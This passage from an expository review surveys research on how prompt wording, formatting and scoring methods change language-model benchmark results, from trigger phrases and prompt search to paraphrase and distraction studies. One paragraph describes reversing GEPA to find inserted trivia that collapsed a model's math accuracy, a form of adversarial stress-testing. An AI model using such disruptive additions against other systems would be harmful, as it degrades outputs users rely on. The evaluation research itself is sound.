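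Irrelevant instructions barely reduced GPT-3's performance in Webson and Pavlick's tests, where it only had to identify the task. Here the task was already clear from the word problem, but the model also needed to write out the steps, and a remark about a restaurant did not lead it to do that.

### Searching for better wording

Kojima and colleagues left open how to find better phrases automatically. Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, treated this as a search for the instruction ρ with the highest expected score:

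ρ* = argmax E[f(ρ, Q, A)]

In the simplest case, f is 1 if the model gives the correct answer A to the question Q after reading the instruction ρ, and 0 otherwise. Nobody can try every possible sentence, so their method, Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), has a language model suggest promising ones:

1. A model sees a few solved examples and proposes instructions that fit them, 50 by default.
2. Software scores each instruction on a small random sample of training questions.
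3. It keeps the best ones and scores them on further questions until only a few remain.
4. A model can then write variations on these, which go back to step 2.
5. The instruction with the highest score wins.

Step 4 brought little improvement, so Zhou and colleagues normally left it out. On 24 simple language tasks, the instructions found by APE did at least as well as ones written by people.

"Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers" describes an automated search for a better trigger phrase than "Let's think step by step". The researchers collected chains of thought that text-davinci-002 had written after that phrase, discarded those with wrong answers, and searched for a phrase starting with "Let's" that made the remaining chains as probable as possible. The best phrase was "Let's work this out in a step by step way to be sure we ...". With it, text-davinci-002 solved 82.0%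 of MultiArith problems, 3.3 points more than with the original phrase, and 43.0% of GSM8K problems, 2.3 points more. The GSM8K test set has 1,319 problems, which gives each score a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the second gain is weak evidence that the new phrase is better. Both gains are much smaller than the gain from asking for steps at all.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, use a method called OPRO, in which a model writes new instructions based on earlier ones and their scores. Each round, the model receives the 20 best instructions so far, listed from lowest to highest score, along with three sample problems. It writes eight new instructions, a second model tries each on about 260 GSM8K training problems, and the results go into the list for the next round. The default is 200 rounds.

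The next table gives GSM8K test scores for PaLM 2-L, a Google model without instruction tuning. Each phrase came at the start of the model's answer.

| Phrase | Origin | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 34.0% |
| Let's work together to solve this problem step by step. | Comparison phrase | 49.4% |
| Let's work this out in a step by step way … | APE | 58.8% |
| Let's solve the problem together. | Comparison phrase | 60.5% |
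| Let's think step by step. | Kojima and colleagues | 71.8% |
| Let's combine our numerical command and clear thinking … | OPRO, written by GPT-4 | 74.5% |
| A little bit of arithmetic and a logical approach … | OPRO, written by GPT-3.5 | 78.5% |
| Break this down. | OPRO, written by PaLM 2-L | 79.9% |
| Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step. | OPRO, written by instruction-tuned PaLM 2-L | 80.2% |

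Telling the model to take a deep breath probably has no special effect. "Break this down." did equally well, given a standard error of just over one point. In the search that produced the deep-breath prompt in round 107, "Let's do the math!" had already reached 78.2% on the training problems by round 6, compared with 80.2% for the deep-breath prompt. The scores of the OPRO phrases are also likely to be slightly too high, because Yang and colleagues chose which phrases to report by their accuracy on the test set.

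The scores of the comparison phrases are harder to explain. "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step" combines the meaning of two other phrases in the table but scored 11 points below one and 22 below the other. The problems were the same and the model used greedy decoding, so sampling noise cannot explain the gaps.

The choice of phrase mattered less for text-bison, a related instruction-tuned model. It solved 56.8% of the problems with no phrase, 64.4% with "Let's think step by step" and 68.5% with the best phrase from OPRO, "Let's work through this problem step-by-step:". The best phrase added about 12 points over no phrase, compared with 46 for PaLM 2-L. An instruction-tuned model may write some steps without being asked, which would leave less room for the phrase to help.

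### Whether winning phrases carry over to other models

The phrase APE found beat "Let's think step by step" on the model used in APE's search. Compared with "Let's think step by step", it scored 13 points lower on PaLM 2-L and about one point higher on text-bison.

A phrase that works better than the standard one on a small model can work worse on a larger model of the same family. *Revisiting OPRO* (2024) reports that the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 solved 29.8% of GSM8K problems with the phrase "The correlation is present", which has no obvious connection to arithmetic, and 24.3% with the standard "Let's think step by step". The 70-billion-weight Llama 2 solved 28.0% with the first phrase and 39.4% with the standard one. OPRO's phrases also did worse than the standard one on Mistral 7B and the 13-billion-weight Llama 2. Gemini Pro's score rose 5.6 points with a long sentence about the utmost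 precision.

Hebenstreit et al. (2024) made the widest early comparison, in *A comparison of chain-of-thought reasoning strategies across datasets and models*. In early 2023, they tried nine requests to reason, plus a prompt with only the question and its options, on six models. They used 198 multiple-choice questions, drawn equally from two general-knowledge, two science and two medical datasets. To combine results from datasets with different numbers of options, they scored the answers with Krippendorff's alpha, which is about zero for guessing and one when every answer is correct.

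| Request to reason | text-davinci-002 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Average of six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Let's think step by step | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| APE's phrase, after the question | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| APE's phrase, before the question | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.50 |

The scores for single models have a margin of error of roughly ±0.08, so most of these differences could be due to chance. The result for text-davinci-002, the model for which Zhou and colleagues had found their phrase, probably isn't. It did much better when the phrase came after the question than when it came before. GPT-4 scored highest with APE's phrase, but its scores with all nine requests lay between 0.74 and 0.83, and the clearest pattern is that asking for reasoning helped it. Hebenstreit et al. concluded that reasoning helped across models and datasets,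 though the small Flan-T5 did about as well without it.

MedQA, a set of medical questions, was a poor test of wording. The average score was 0.21 without a request to reason and between 0.19 and 0.25 with the various requests. Four of the six models did not do much better than guessing, so even a good phrase could hardly have shown an effect.

### Searching for whole instructions

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) searches for a full set of instructions rather than a phrase. It tries a prompt on a few examples and gives a language model the complete record, including the reasoning, the scores and any written feedback, such as which requirements an answer failed to meet. That model identifies what went wrong and rewrites the prompt. If the new version does better on the same examples, GEPA adds it to the pool of candidates.

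A search that always revises the best prompt so far tends to stop finding better ones. GEPA instead picks the prompt to revise from all those that have the top score on at least one validation example, leaving out any that another prompt matches or beats on every example. On four tasks with the small open model Qwen3 8B, this raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 points when the search always revised the best prompt so far.

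One task was to write a search query for a second round of document retrieval. The original prompt was a single line naming the inputs and the output. GEPA's version explains that the first search has already found some of the documents and that the query should target what is missing. For example, if the first document gives the population of one parish but the question is about the whole region, the query should be about the region.

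Instructions of this kind carry over to other models better than trigger phrases do. GPT-4.1 Mini's average score on six tasks rose by 12.2 points with prompts optimized for it and by 9.0 points with prompts optimized for Qwen3 8B. The Qwen3 8B prompts raised its score on HotpotQA, the task with the search queries, from 38.0% to 65.7%, but added only 3.3 and 1.1 points on two sets of mathematics problems. Instructions probably transfer better because any model that can read a task description can use it, whereas the effect of a trigger phrase depends on how a particular model tends to continue it. GEPA's large gains are therefore mostly evidence of the value of better task descriptions rather than of sensitivity to wording.

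### When models reason without being asked

In a chat model, the trigger phrase is part of the user's message and no longer begins the model's answer, so it became a less reliable way to get reasoning. *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human-Robot Interactions?* (2024) reports that GPT-4, when asked for a numerical score with "Let's think step-by-step" at the end of the prompt, sometimes gave no reasoning or gave it only after the score. A more explicit instruction to put the reasons first worked, but GPT-4's scores then agreed less well with people's scores than when it had not reasoned.

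Chat models also began to write out steps without being asked. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), the Wharton group that tested threats and politeness, examined how much asking for steps still helped. They gave eight models the 198 GPQA Diamond questions, 25 times with each of three prompts. One prompt told the model to answer directly without any explanation or thinking, one told it to think step by step, and the third made neither request and set no answer format.

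Asking the five ordinary models to reason in steps raised their average accuracy over the direct prompt. The gain ranged from 4.4 points for GPT-4o mini, which was not statistically significant, to 13.5 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Responses took 35% to 600% longer. A user who added the request to an ordinary question would gain less, because the direct prompt forbids reasoning, and most models wrote a short chain of thought when given neither instruction.

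The answers also became less consistent for some models. Meincke and colleagues measured the share of questions that a model got right in all 25 runs. This share rose by 10.1 percentage points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and did not change significantly for GPT-4o, but it fell for the other three models, including by 17.2 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro. A model's average accuracy can rise even as this share falls, because a few more errors on easy questions can greatly reduce the share while larger gains on hard questions raise the average. For example, a model that answers an easy question correctly 99% of the time has a 78% chance of getting it right in all 25 runs, if the runs are independent. At 95%, the chance is 28%.

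Reasoning models gained very little from the request to reason. Average accuracy rose by 2.9 points for OpenAI's o3-mini and 3.1 for its o4-mini, and fell by 3.3 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The share of questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash always got right fell by 13.1 points. The request made responses 20% to 80% slower, adding 10 to 20 seconds.

Meincke and colleagues also found that different versions of the request had negligible effects. A model that reasons anyway does not need a particular phrase to start reasoning. In 2022, by contrast, text-davinci-002 lost 21 points without the words "step by step".

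Other parts of the prompt can still cause a reasoning model to fail. Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's goal, so that it searched for additions that lower the score without contradicting the task or removing necessary information. It inserted trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins around the ordinary instructions. On 30 problems from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, with five runs each, GPT-5 mini's accuracy fell from 76% to 10%. The answer format seems to have caused the drop. The prompt showed "final answer" in angle brackets where the number belonged, and most responses ended with those words instead of a number. The result shows that a prompt can badly disrupt the format of an answer, but the model may well have solved many of the problems.

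### What developers advise now

OpenAI and Anthropic no longer treat a request for step-by-step reasoning as a standard part of a prompt. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, written for models such as o3 and o4-mini, says the request is unnecessary and can sometimes make results worse. It recommends short, clear prompts that are specific about the goal. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI advises developers to describe the result they want and to list steps only if the exact process matters.

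OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* states that its ordinary GPT models, which don't reason by default, benefit from more explicit instructions about how to do a task. GPT-5.1 has a setting that turns reasoning off. OpenAI says that a prompt can still get more careful reasoning from the model in this mode, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI publishes prompting guide for GPT-5.1*.

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* gives similar advice but does not reject every request to reason. A general request, such as "think thoroughly", often leads to better reasoning than a plan written by the user. The guide suggests asking for step-by-step reasoning as a fallback when a model's built-in thinking is off, though some models may still refuse to write out their reasoning in the answer. It also recommends asking a model to check its work, except for Claude Opus 5, which does so anyway and may check excessively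 if told to.

Developers now control how much a model reasons mainly through a separate effort setting. In OpenAI's sample code for GPT-6.2 Astra, the developer sets the effort to "low", and the prompt contains only the programming task. Claude Fable 5.2 has a similar setting, and its thinking is always on. When Anthropic tested an instruction to answer directly without deliberating, the model kept thinking at medium effort and above, so the company advises lowering the effort level instead. Anthropic's guide includes no accuracy figures for this test. On some other Claude models, developers can still use the prompt to influence how often the model thinks. Anthropic suggests telling these models that thinking takes time and that they should respond directly when in doubt, which is the opposite of the purpose of "Let's think step by step".

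## Measuring how much wording changes scores

Trigger phrases that ask a model to reason change what it does before it answers, so their gains are only partly due to wording. To measure prompt sensitivity itself, researchers keep the task fixed, ask each question in several phrasings and compare the results. Some have found accuracy gaps of more than 70 points between prompts that differ only in punctuation and layout, while others have found almost no difference. Much of the disagreement comes from how they scored the answers and which measure they reported.

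### Four questions in four phrasings

Suppose a model answers four questions, each worded four ways that don't change the correct answer. In the table, 1 stands for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| | Phrasing 1 | Phrasing 2 | Phrasing 3 | Phrasing 4 | Average | Variance across phrasings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Question 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
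| Question 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Question 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | | |

Whether the model answers questions 2 and 3 correctly depends on the wording, but every phrasing scores 50%, so the scores alone don't show this effect.

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) defines the spread, a widely quoted measure, as the highest accuracy in a set of equivalent formats minus the lowest. Here the spread is zero, and so is the standard deviation of the four scores. The spread depends only on the two extremes and tends to grow as researchers try more phrasings, so a spread from 10 phrasings is not comparable with one from 300. The standard deviation uses all the scores and is less affected by how many there are.

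Wang's split of the variance does reveal the changes, once phrasings take the place of repeated runs. If Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, x is the question and p the phrasing, then

Var(Y) = Varₓ(E_p[Y]) + Eₓ(Var_p[Y])

Varₓ(E_p[Y]) is the variance between questions. The four question averages are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and their squared distances from the overall average of 0.5 have a mean of (0.25 + 0 + 0 + 0.25)/4 = 0.125. Eₓ(Var_p[Y]) is the average variance within a question across phrasings, which is (0 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0)/4 = 0.125. The total variance is 0.25, half of which comes from wording.

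A worst-case measure counts a question as correct only if the model gets it right in every phrasing. The model in the table scores 25% on this measure, because only question 1 qualifies. *Brittlebench* cites Cao and colleagues (2024), who argue that worst-case performance is more informative to users than average performance. However, the measure gets stricter with every phrasing added.

Other measures compare rankings of models. For two templates that each rank the same models without ties, Kendall's τ is

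τ = (P − Q) / (P + Q)

where P is the number of pairs of models that both templates put in the same order and Q the number they put in opposite orders. The share of reversed pairs is therefore (1 − τ)/2. Spearman's ρ is similar but gives more weight to models that move several places. With only four models, a single swap of neighbors lowers ρ from 1 to 0.8. For many templates at once, researchers use Kendall's W:

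W = 12 Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² / (m²(n³ − n))

Here m templates rank n models, Rᵢ is the sum of model i's ranks, and R̄ is the average of those sums. W is 1 if all the templates give the same ranking and close to 0 if there is no agreement among the rankings.

### Colons, spaces and capital letters

Sclar and colleagues studied changes to a prompt's formatting that leave its words the same. Their tool, FormatSpread, takes a template such as "Passage: … || Answer: …" and varies its separators, spacing, capitalization and numbering style. They ran it on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks with Llama 2, Falcon and GPT-3.5 models, keeping the demonstrations and their order fixed.

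Across 10 random formats per task, the median spread in accuracy was 7.5 points. The largest spread for the 13-billion-weight Llama 2 was 76 points. In a task that involved judging whether a passage contained a stereotype about gender, profession, race or religion, replacing the colons after "passage" and "answer" with spaces raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%, a gap of 78 points. Guessing among four labels would normally do much better than 4.3%, so the colons probably pushed the model toward particular wrong labels.

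Some spread would appear even if all formats were equally good. If formats changed the results of individual questions at random, with a within-question variance of 0.125 as in the small table, the best and worst of ten formats would differ by about 3.4 points on 1,000 questions. The median spread was about twice that, so format mattered on many tasks. Gaps of more than 70 points were rare.

Larger models, instruction tuning and more demonstrations did not remove the effect. With 320 formats per task and one demonstration, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 had a median spread of 17.1 points and a maximum of 87.6, while GPT-3.5 had a median of 6.4 and a maximum of 56.2. Running every format on every question would have taken too much compute, so FormatSpread tests formats in small batches and uses most of its evaluations on those that might still be the best or the worst. With 51,200 evaluations,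 it came within one point of the true spread. Dividing the same number of evaluations equally among the formats gave an error of up to four points.

Changing the format could also reverse which model scored higher. When one of the 13- and 70-billion-weight Llama 2 models beat the other by at least two points, there was a 14% probability that the other would win by at least two points in a different format. In 76% of those reversals, both results were statistically significant. Sclar and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers who compare models report a range of scores across formats. They consider a single format good enough for someone building a product who has found one that works.

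Their results also gave an early sign that the scoring method matters. They mostly ranked the permitted answers by probability, but for some tests they checked whether the model's output began with the expected answer. A small edit changed accuracy by five points or more in 11% of cases when they ranked answers and in 24% when they checked the output.

### Paraphrased instructions

In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) tested changes in wording rather than layout. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite the instructions for 25 tasks, removed the faulty versions by hand and kept about 200 paraphrases per task. Including a smaller set of instructions written by people, the study covered 39 tasks and 20 models, none of them a reasoning model.

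Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the average performance of one Flan-T5 model by 28% and raised that of a larger one by 46%. On one task, T0++ ranked first of 11 models with one paraphrase and ninth with another. For 15 of the 25 tasks, at least one pair of paraphrases produced rankings with a negative τ, which means that the two rankings put more pairs of models in opposite orders than in the same order.

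Those examples are extremes. Two hundred paraphrases form 19,900 pairs, and each score came from only 100 questions, so the most contradictory pair would disagree strongly even if most paraphrases gave similar rankings. Kendall's W is better evidence because it measures agreement across all the paraphrases. It was between 0.27 and 0.54 on ten simple language tasks, such as writing a word without a certain letter, and between 0.63 and 0.87 on 15 harder ones. Agreement may have been higher on the harder tasks because their prompts included an example of the answer format. The researchers scored those answers by exact string matching, which counts a correct answer in an unexpected form as wrong.

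Mizrahi and colleagues argue that the right measure depends on the purpose of the evaluation. A developer using a model for one task can search for a good prompt, so the model's best score is relevant. Someone who wants to know how well a model performs on whatever users type needs its average score over many prompts, and perhaps also how much the scores vary.

### Separators and the order of options

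Su and colleagues tried 30 separators between demonstrations and found that the choice moved the MMLU scores of small open models by 18 to 29 points. GPT-4o's score ranged from 33.0% with a question mark to 78.6% with "@", a spread of 45.6 points. Its average was 69.3%, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points. The question mark alone accounts for more than half of the variance, so the spread mostly reflects one bad separator. Open models had smaller spreads on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, ranging from 1.8 to 10.5 points across the four tested.

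The order of the options in a multiple-choice question should not matter either. Suppose a model knows the answer to 60% of the questions and picks A for the rest. It scores 70% if the correct answers are spread evenly over A, B, C and D, 100% if they are all moved to A, and 60% if they are all moved to D. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) cite four studies from 2024 and 2025 in which the order or the labels of the options affected scores and rankings. Labels also mattered in Sclar and colleagues' experiments, where numbering style was one of the few formatting features with a clear effect of its own.

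### What counts as a pass

When a model answers the same question many times, researchers also have to decide how to score it. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each GPQA Diamond question 100 times per prompt in *Prompting Science Report 1*, the study that compared "please" with "I order you". They used three separate standards, counting a question as passed if the model was right in all 100 runs, at least 90, or at least 51.

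They compared prompts including the standard one, which tells the model what sentence to use when giving its answer, and a version without that instruction. The instruction helped under some rules but not others.

| Right answers needed to pass | Questions GPT-4o passed with the standard prompt | Drop without the format instruction, GPT-4o | Drop without the format instruction, GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
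| All 100 | 30% | 8.6 points | 12.1 points |
| At least 90 | 36% | 5.6 points | 10.1 points |
| At least 51 | 47% | 1.5 points | −1.5 points |

The drops are highly significant in the first row and not significant in the last. The instruction apparently made the models more consistent without much changing their most common answer. Part of the drop may also come from scoring, because software can extract an answer more easily from a prescribed sentence.

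The choice between "please" and "I order you" made a significant difference in only one of six comparisons.

Meincke and colleagues also report that under the strictest rule neither model did significantly better than random guessing, which they put at 25%. That baseline applies to someone who guesses once per question and repeats the same answer every time. Making a new guess each time would almost never produce 100 correct answers in a row, so a pass rate of 30% is evidence of knowledge, even if it shows that the models were unreliable.

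### When a second model judges the answers

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argued in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of prompt sensitivity came from how answers were scored, while most researchers at the time treated it as a weakness of language models. They tested seven models, including Gemma-2 9B, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on six benchmarks with 12 templates each, and scored the answers in two ways.

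For multiple-choice questions, the older method compares the probabilities of the options, as in the film review example, without letting the model write an answer. This can fail if a template leads the model to start with other words, such as "The correct option is", because the probabilities of the options at that point may be a poor guide to the answer it would have given. In the newer method, the model writes a response, and a judge model uses the question and the correct answer to check whether the response is right.

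On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the 12 templates when Hua and colleagues scored answers by their probabilities, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, its average accuracy was 90% and the standard deviation was half a point. Guessing would give 25%, so for some templates the older method captured almost none of what Gemma-2 knew. Using GPT-4o mini instead of Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge made almost no difference.

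Rule-based scoring can work if the rules are good. For MATH, a set of competition problems, Hua and colleagues used software that recognizes algebraically equivalent answers. Model rankings were as consistent across templates with this software as with the judge, with an average ρ of 0.96 for both.

The multiple-choice experiments show that the probability of an option right after the prompt can be far more sensitive to wording than the answer a model writes. Most people read written answers, so for them the large early figures exaggerate the problem. The experiments do not show that the earlier scoring missed correct answers the models were already giving, because the judged models were not only scored differently but could also write out a response, possibly with some reasoning.

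### Stable averages and changing answers

To check the judge, people marked one model's responses for each benchmark, covering 50 questions in all 12 templates. Their verdicts closely matched the judge's. Correctness was the same in all 12 templates for only 73% of the questions, and for 52% on GPQA Diamond. Hua and colleagues still took the check as further evidence that templates have minimal impact.

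The table combines these results with the agreement between rankings, measured by the average ρ over all pairs of templates. Both ranking columns use the same set of models. The last column shows Hua and colleagues' agreement statistic, Fleiss's κ, converted into the variance split. With 12 templates, the share of variance from wording is (1 − κ) × 11/12.

| Benchmark | Ranking agreement, older scoring | Ranking agreement, judge | Questions with the same result in all 12 templates | Share of variance from wording |
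|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% | 22% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% | 25% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% | 30% |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% | 25% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% | 20% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | – | 0.81 | 88% | 19% |

Gemma-2's results on ARC-Challenge are a real example of the pattern in the small table. Its overall score hardly moved across templates, yet changing the template changed whether its answer was right on 14% of the questions. The models used greedy decoding, so sampling noise can explain little of this. Each benchmark had 50 questions, so the percentages are rough. For example, the 52% for GPQA has a standard error of about 7 points.

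Hua and colleagues' conclusion therefore holds for benchmark scores but not for single answers. Even for scores, it holds less well on GPQA Diamond, the hardest test, where judged rankings of the four open models still agreed only moderately across templates, at 0.50. Agreement rises to 0.90 when the three commercial models are included, presumably because they clearly outperformed the open models with every template.

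### Typos, line breaks and paraphrases

*Brittlebench*, published by Meta researchers in March 2026, applied 15 kinds of edit to six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU, ARC and GPQA. It reports that the edits lowered scores by up to 12%. The table gives the accuracy on the original questions and the drop in percentage points for each group of edits. A minus sign means accuracy rose.

| Model | Original accuracy | Typos, deleted words, odd spacing | Quotation marks, spaces or line breaks around the prompt | Added roles or emotional phrases | Paraphrases | Average drop |
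|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 78.6% | 3.2 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0% | 5.5 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, zero-shot | 58.4% | 3.4 | 3.7 | 1.3 | −0.8 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3 32B, zero-shot | 54.8% | 2.0 | 6.4 | 0.9 | −1.1 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3 4B, few-shot | 56.0% | 1.9 | 8.2 | 1.3 | −1.1 | 2.5 |

The largest drop, 12.8 points, happened when the researchers put line breaks around few-shot prompts for Qwen3 4B, the smallest model in the study. Line breaks lowered GPT-5's score by only 0.1 points and raised Claude's by one point. The open and commercial models differ in size and quality, but *Brittlebench* also scored them differently. It compared the probabilities of the answer options for the open models, the method that Hua and colleagues criticize, and had the commercial models write the letter of their answer. An extra line break just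 before the answer could easily change the probabilities without changing what the model would have written, so the 12.8-point drop is weak evidence about written answers.

The effect of typos and missing words is harder to dismiss, because they lowered every model's score with either kind of scoring. Typos alone lowered Claude's score by 4.3 points and GPT-5's by 9.3. In a separate test of Claude, the researchers left out any question for which their software could not find an answer. Typos, deleted words and extra spaces still lowered Claude's accuracy by 2.8 points without a chain of thought and 2.4 points with one.

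Not all of these edits strictly preserve meaning. Deleting common words such as "from" and "to" can remove information that a person would also need. The researchers checked the edits by turning each text into a list of numbers and comparing the lists, but this method gives high similarity scores to texts that share most of their words, even if one small word reverses the meaning. Human raters found nearly all of the paraphrases, which GPT-4o wrote, to be good. Claude's scores barely changed with the paraphrases, and the open models' scores usually rose slightly.

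GPT-5 is the exception. It lost 5.0 points on paraphrases, 3.7 points when only the spaces around punctuation changed, and about 4 points with an added role. The losses are similar even though the edits are very different, so they may have a common cause other than the wording. GPT-5 was also running with minimal reasoning, and the result may not hold with more reasoning or for models released since.

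The effects of edits could add up. Applying two kinds of edit together lowered Qwen3 8B's accuracy on MMLU by up to about 45%, depending on which edits were combined and in what order.

A single kind of edit changed the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. That figure includes any swap, even between practically tied models such as Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 8B, whose original averages with few-shot prompts were 55.96% and 55.97%. The correlations better show how much the rankings moved. Without demonstrations, ρ was 0.63 for line breaks around the prompt but between 0.84 and 0.89 for the three kinds of paraphrase.

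In the variance split, edits account for about half of the variance for most open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. These shares are upper bounds because they include chance variation, so they are compatible with the 19% to 30% that follow from Hua and colleagues' human check. The two studies seem to disagree mainly because one emphasizes how little the average score changes and the other how often individual answers change.

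### Synonyms and sentence structure

Kostić and colleagues tested 23 models, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights. They had Llama 3.3 either replace words with synonyms or change sentence structure, for instance from active to passive. On MMLU, synonyms lowered accuracy by an average of 7.7 points and structural changes by 1.6.

The synonyms probably damaged some of the questions. One MMLU item asks which approach expresses the psychologist Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others. The answer is "Hierarchy of needs", the established name of Maslow's theory, but the rewritten version changed it to "Ladder of necessities", which might confuse a psychology student too. When a question tests whether someone knows a term, replacing the term changes the task, so part of the 7.7 points comes from damaged questions.

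Results on the other two benchmarks support this reading. In SQuAD, where the model has to find the answer in a passage, the rewriting left the answer unchanged, and synonyms lowered the score by 3.4 points on a measure of word overlap. On AMEGA, a set of open clinical questions whose answers are marked by a model against guidelines, synonyms lowered the score by 1.25 points out of 50.

On SQuAD, stricter scoring made the effect of wording larger. For the same answers from GPT-5 mini, synonyms lowered the score by 4.0 points when the answer had to match exactly, 3.5 points when partial overlap counted, and 1.6 points on a measure of similar meaning.

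Model rankings changed little in the study by Kostić and colleagues, although they conclude that leaderboards are unstable. On MMLU, τ was 0.98 after the change of words, so only two or three of the 253 pairs formed by the 23 models switched order. The lowest τ in the study, 0.87, corresponds to about 16 pairs. They also found that larger models lost more on MMLU, with a correlation of 0.84 between model size and the drop in score. However, small models' scores had less room to fall. Llama 3.2 1B, which lost 0.9 points, started at 25.7%, about the level of guessing.

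*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study with more models, also found lower scores but stable rankings. GPT-4o mini paraphrased nearly 53,000 questions five times each, leaving the answer options unchanged. On MMLU, 28 of 34 models did worse with the paraphrases, five did about as well and one did better. The rankings had a τ above 0.9 on all six benchmarks. On average, the models gave more than one answer across the six versions of a question for 15% to 30% of the questions. The scoring again used the probability of the first token, so written answers might have varied less.

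Lunardi and colleagues also found that consistency can be a sign of failure. Among models with up to 15 billion weights, the less accurate ones tended to be more consistent. Six of the 34 models scored 22% to 27% on every benchmark, which is what a model would get by choosing the same option every time. A model that did this would get the same score however the questions were worded. Among larger models, the more accurate ones tended to be more consistent, with a correlation of 0.79.

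Wording affects answers even to yes-or-no questions, which leave little room for errors in reading the answer. Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency*, tested open and commercial models with synonyms, antonyms and phrases that invite agreement. Many models became more likely to say yes when the question invited agreement, and replacing a word with its antonym made their answers especially inconsistent. Some of these tendencies were present before the models learned to follow instructions, and later training did not fully remove them.

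## Reasoning problems with changed wording

School mathematics problems are useful for studying wording because anyone can check whether an edit should change the answer. In one problem from *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, for a total of 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. The table shows four ways to edit this problem.

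| Edit | Example | Right answer | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| New names | Oliver's kiwis become Amina's plums | 190 | Whether the answer depends on details that play no part in the sum |
| New numbers | 31 on Friday, 46 on Saturday | 139 | Whether the model can carry out the method or only recall a result |
| Irrelevant sentence | Five of Sunday's kiwis were a bit smaller than average | 190 | Whether the model can tell which facts matter |
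| One altered word | "Half as many" on Sunday | 124 | Whether the model notices that the task has changed |

Changing the names in a problem or adding irrelevant sentences preserves its meaning, so a different answer after either change is a sign of prompt sensitivity. Changing the numbers or altering other words creates a new task. New numbers can also make the arithmetic harder, which was a major issue in the dispute over GSM-Symbolic.

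### Irrelevant sentences

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, built a test called GSM-IC from 100 GSM8K problems. They added one irrelevant sentence just before the question in each problem, varying its topic, the people it mentioned and the size of its numbers. This gave 58,052 problems, of which they used 4,000. With one worked demonstration, the accuracy of OpenAI's code-davinci-002 fell from 95.0% on the original problems to 72.4%.

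In one problem, Maria uses an $8 bar of soap every two months, and the question is how much she will spend on soap in a year. The changed version adds an irrelevant sentence about her neighbor, who buys shampoo and moisturizer every ten months. The right answer is $48. With an ordinary chain of thought, the model multiplied $8 by 12 and answered $96. With a prompt that first breaks the problem into smaller questions, it used the neighbor's ten months and answered $960. An extra sentence can apparently disrupt the reasoning even when the model leaves its number out of the calculation, as in the $96 answer.

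Sentences on the same topic as the problem lowered accuracy more than unrelated ones, such as a remark about somebody's shoe size. Accuracy was 63.1% with on-topic sentences and 80.7% with unrelated ones.

Some of the drop from 95.0% may come from how Shi and colleagues chose the problems. They kept only problems that at least one of their prompting methods had solved. The same model with the same prompt solved 60.3% of a broader GSM8K sample, so the 100 problems probably include some that the model solved by luck, and almost any edit could have made it fail on those.

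The model solved only 6% of the 100 problems with every added sentence it was tested on. This measure is strict because each problem had about 40 versions. A model that made independent errors on just 5% of versions would get all 40 right for only 13% of problems.

The model could usually solve the altered problems. When Shi and colleagues sampled 20 chains of thought per problem, at least one chain was right for 99.7% of problems, and a majority vote was right for 88.1%. Telling the model to "feel free to ignore irrelevant information" raised single-chain accuracy from 72.4% to 77.8%. The same instruction lowered accuracy on ordinary GSM8K problems only slightly, from 60.3% to 58.8%, which suggests that it rarely led the model to ignore relevant facts.

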